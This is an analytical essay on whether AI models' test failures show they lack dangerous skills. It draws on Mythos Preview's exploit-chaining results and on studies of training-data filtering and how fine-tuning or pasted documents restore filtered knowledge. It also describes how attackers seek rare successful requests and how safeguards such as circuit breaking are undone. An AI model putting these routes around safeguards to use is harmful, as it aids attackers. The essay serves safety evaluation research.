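Step 2 is false if "explicit instruction" means showing a model how to do something, because small models have learned combinations of skills that nobody showed them, guided only by a reward for correct answers. The step is more plausible if the phrase means telling a model what to do, since a language model produces nothing until it gets a prompt. But a model that needs a prompt could still carry out any attack that someone asks for, so on this reading step 2 gives little reason to think a model is safe.

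The argument works best against the fear that a model will do something dangerous that nobody asked for, but even here it has a gap. People who use a model as an agent give it a goal and let it choose the steps. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told Anthropic's model to attack a simulated company network, and the model had to find the 32 steps itself. The model did what the testers asked, but a model that can find 32 steps towards a goal could also choose steps that the person who set the goal did not expect or want.

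### No success in 10,000 attempts

Testers cannot observe that a model lacks a skill, only that it fails. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task 10,000 times in a row. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this happening is

(1 − p)^10,000.

A model that succeeds with probability 0.0003 on each independent attempt has about a 5% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. By the usual statistical standard, 10,000 failures with no successes therefore rule out only success rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 300 successes. More generally, n failures with no successes rule out only rates above about 3/n, so ruling out rates above one in a billion would take about three billion failures.

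A success rate of 3 in 10,000 may still be dangerous, because an attacker who can tell which attempt worked may need only one success. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* gives an example in which 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview cost $20,000 in computing. At $20 per run and a success rate of 3 in 10,000, each success would cost about $67,000.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some requests work much better than others. Suppose one request in 50,000 always gets a dangerous answer and the rest never do. A test with 1,000 different requests would miss the problem 98% of the time, but a million requests from users would produce about 20 dangerous answers.

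None of this makes it likely that a model has every skill it fails to show. A model that has failed 10,000 times may well have a success rate of zero. But that rate applies only to the model as it was during the test, and further training can change it. One of Qu's small models failed every test problem before reinforcement learning and succeeded in 47.6% of attempts afterwards.

### Users, tools and later training

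Some people will very likely give a model harmful instructions, as the university's own exception for fraud assumes. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, discusses a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He interprets it to mean the agencies believe that powerful AI hacking tools can no longer be restricted to people with good intentions.

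A developer can also teach a dangerous skill without meaning to. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Developers want all of these, so they will probably keep training models in ways that also make them better at hacking.

The missing instruction can also come from a web page. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on how models work internally, points out that a model trained without a dangerous ability may still acquire it through tools such as online search. The review concludes that this limits what developers can guarantee by changing training alone.

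### Harmless parts and familiar skills

A model may also become dangerous by combining skills that are harmless separately. Software attacks are a clear example, because many flaws are of little use to an attacker on their own. Understanding AI reports that this is true of most flaws in the Linux operating system, and that Anthropic's testers had nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview combining two, three or four of them into a working attack.

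Security researchers use the word "primitive" for a building block of an attack. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried in Anthropic's internal testing by Mythos Preview's ability to both turn flaws into primitives and combine primitives into complete attacks. They report results from ExploitBench, a test with 41 already fixed flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same supporting software, though one did it twice with its own.

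One of these attacks followed a plan that human experts had rejected as too complex. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, had discussed the plan privately with the person who wrote an earlier attack on the same flaw, and both had dismissed it. Mythos Preview carried it out although nobody had published anything about using the technique on this flaw. The model may have known every part of the plan from its training, but nobody had shown it the combination.

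Testing combinations in advance is difficult because there are so many. With 100 harmless operations, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, sequences of four. A team that checked 1,000 a day would need about 274 years. Most of these would be useless and experts could skip many, but experts had also dismissed the plan that Mythos Preview used.

Some harms require no new skill or combination of skills. A model that writes convincing letters can already help a fraudster, and a better model may mainly make the fraud cheaper. Training that only makes old skills more reliable can matter just as much. If the steps of a 32-step attack are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of its attempts, while a model with 98% reliability per step completes it in about 52%.

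### Was the jump in hacking ability predictable?

The university also called language models predictable, and the progress of AI hacking in 2026 tests this claim. In April, Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

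The evidence for a jump in *finding* flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined.

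One of Anthropic's tests shows that one model's failures reveal little about what the next model can do. The company runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached level 3 once and never got higher. By the 3/n rule, their rate of reaching level 5 was probably below 4.3 in 10,000. That estimate may have been right for those models, but Mythos Preview reached level 5 ten times, a rate of about 14 in 10,000.

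People who study the trend closely have also had to revise their estimates. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks, in the time they take human experts, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI warns in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

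Anthropic's forecast was not much better. It estimated that other companies would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within a month that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. However, Epoch AI notes that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and that the April version was much stronger, so Anthropic's estimate may have been closer than it first appeared.

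A seven-month error is tolerable in a forecast, and anyone who extended the trend would have expected models to reach this level soon. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders, so the results do not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company. But the university had also said that models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 refute this. Its researchers could reply that their later account does not cover Mythos Preview, because it works as an agent with tools. They could not then use that account to judge whether such agents are safe.

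### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The argument is stronger if a developer removes all text about a dangerous subject before training. The developer then has a reason, besides the model's failures on tests, to expect that the model lacks the knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might be relevant to biological weapons. They used published research and test questions that serve as a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous information. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the text and some with filtered text. Their filter has two stages:

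1. A program searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from papers on the subject. It keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms.
2. A small classifier, itself a trained neural network, reads the remaining documents and removes those that really are about the dangerous subject.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

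A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a second test, in which a model rates each possible answer separately, so it can't compare them. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

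O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the filtered subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens about it, which took 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the subject and received safeguards afterwards. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, apparently because they had little to restore.

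Filtering did not help when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from summaries of research papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Researchers at the University of Bath had used in-context learning to explain why models were safe, but here it let models use knowledge that their developers had filtered out. Circuit breaking did block these answers, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with helpful text in the prompt.

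This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. They also asked Claude for questions that anyone with the summary could easily answer, so the test shows that a filtered model can understand a text on the subject, but not that it could guide a long project. Still, the test does show that a model can work on a subject that was kept out of its training.

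### Which skills can a filter keep out?

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without abusive text can still be abusive, and were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't require that kind of knowledge.

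Filtering training data is probably a poor way to keep a model from learning to hack, if Anthropic is right that hacking ability comes from general skill in programming and reasoning. There may be no separate set of documents that teaches it. A developer could remove manuals on breaking into computers, but a good programmer who has never read one can still notice that a program fails to check its input.

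Even factual knowledge can get past a data filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. As a harmless test case, they tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology.

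The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but did no worse on subjects unrelated to medicine. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than these.

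But to filter out dangerous text, developers must first recognise it among billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labelling at this scale a critical challenge. It describes an alternative in which training steers knowledge of a subject into particular weights, so that developers can remove it later. One such method still worked when its users had identified only half of the harmful examples, which is too few for ordinary filtering to work.

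### How much training brings the knowledge back?

The figure of 7,000 measures how much a model failed to learn, not how hard it would be to teach the model afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the second quantity, again with medicine as the test case. They counted how many tokens of medical research a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

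| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing the knowledge after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject | 2.09 million |

The suppression happens during pretraining. At regular intervals, one training step adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This made the knowledge about 20 times as hard to bring back as removing documents alone. In models a ninth of the size, the knowledge was only three times as hard to bring back, so this method too may work better in larger models.

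The absolute numbers are still tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of *The Hobbit*, and two million is about 20 such books. These models had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so extra training equal to 0.01% of that overcame even the strongest protection in the table.

This result looks very different from that of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted 305 million tokens. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. To predict medical papers well, a model has to learn both their style, which it may pick up quickly, and the facts they report, whereas answering questions requires the facts. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical questions, and the suppressed model still did worse than the one with only document filtering after much longer fine-tuning, equal to 0.08% of pretraining. The studies also differed in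 subject, model size and amount of training, so nobody can yet say how many tokens it would take to teach a filtered model a dangerous subject.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider their own figure large, because anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle, because the substitute data and questions they used cost over $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Filtering may therefore deter an amateur for longer than it would a well-funded group with its own experts.

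### What tests can support

"No new skills" does not show that a model is safe, but research on what models can learn does support conditional forecasts. For example, a tester might forecast that a model with certain software and a set limit on computing will complete a particular kind of attack in fewer than 3 of 10,000 attempts. Even this modest claim can help a developer decide whether to release the model to a limited group.

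Some evidence suggests that such forecasts can cover more requests than were tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request in a small test gets a harmful answer, even if the model refused every time it was asked. It then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. The negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows by a given factor.

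Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works once in 9 million attempts, and the most effective of 10,000 works once in 3,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 16 and 8. If the value halves again when the number of requests grows another hundredfold, it will be about 4 for a million requests, so the most effective of them will work about once in 55 attempts. A tester who looked only at the first 100 requests would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

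Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for harmful chemical and biological information. They used 900 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 was to succeed, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. Such forecasts are useful but far from a guarantee, and they apply only if later requests resemble the ones in the test, which may not hold once someone invents a new way of tricking the model.

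Forecasts about further training need more conditions, because what reinforcement learning can add depends on the rewards and on any worked examples the model is trained on first. Ruling out a lucky success during training also takes far more attempts than the training itself. Suppose a developer plans a run with N attempts at a task and wants a 95% chance that all of them fail. The success rate must then be below about 0.051/N. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 58N test attempts, all of them failures. Even this assumes that practice on other tasks during the run does not raise the success rate.

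Testers can learn more from trying to teach a model the skill than from watching it fail. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that if a model still lacks a skill after many different attempts to bring it out, including fine-tuning, this is strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary machinery. Such evidence could form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, but it would apply only to the attempts that testers made or could reasonably rule out.

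### What a lasting guarantee would have to survive

A guarantee that a model will stay safe because it lacks a skill would have to hold through at least these changes:

- **More computing per attempt.** AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on each simulated attack, and its results were still improving at that limit.
- **Better software around the model.** In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser credits its sudden success in finding flaws partly to more capable models and partly to much better techniques for steering and combining them.
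- **Updates to the same model.** The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed a second simulated attack, called Cooling Tower. AISI later received a newer version, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.
- **New information.** Users can paste documents into a prompt, and a model with a search tool can find them itself.
- **Fine-tuning by other people.** Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.
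- **Deliberate attacks.** An attacker will look for the rare request that works and may use several methods at once, such as fine-tuning a model and also giving it helpful documents.
- **The next model.** Even a perfect guarantee for one model says nothing about its successor or a competitor's model.

Developers who keep the weights to themselves can prevent some of these changes by stopping outsiders from fine-tuning the model, checking requests and answers, and deciding which tools it may use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could filter a dangerous subject out of the training data and then give trusted users access to a separate database about it. Those users could do legitimate research with the model, while other users would get a model that knows little about the subject and cannot look it up in the database. Safety would then depend on who controls the model and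 the database as well as on what the model has learned.
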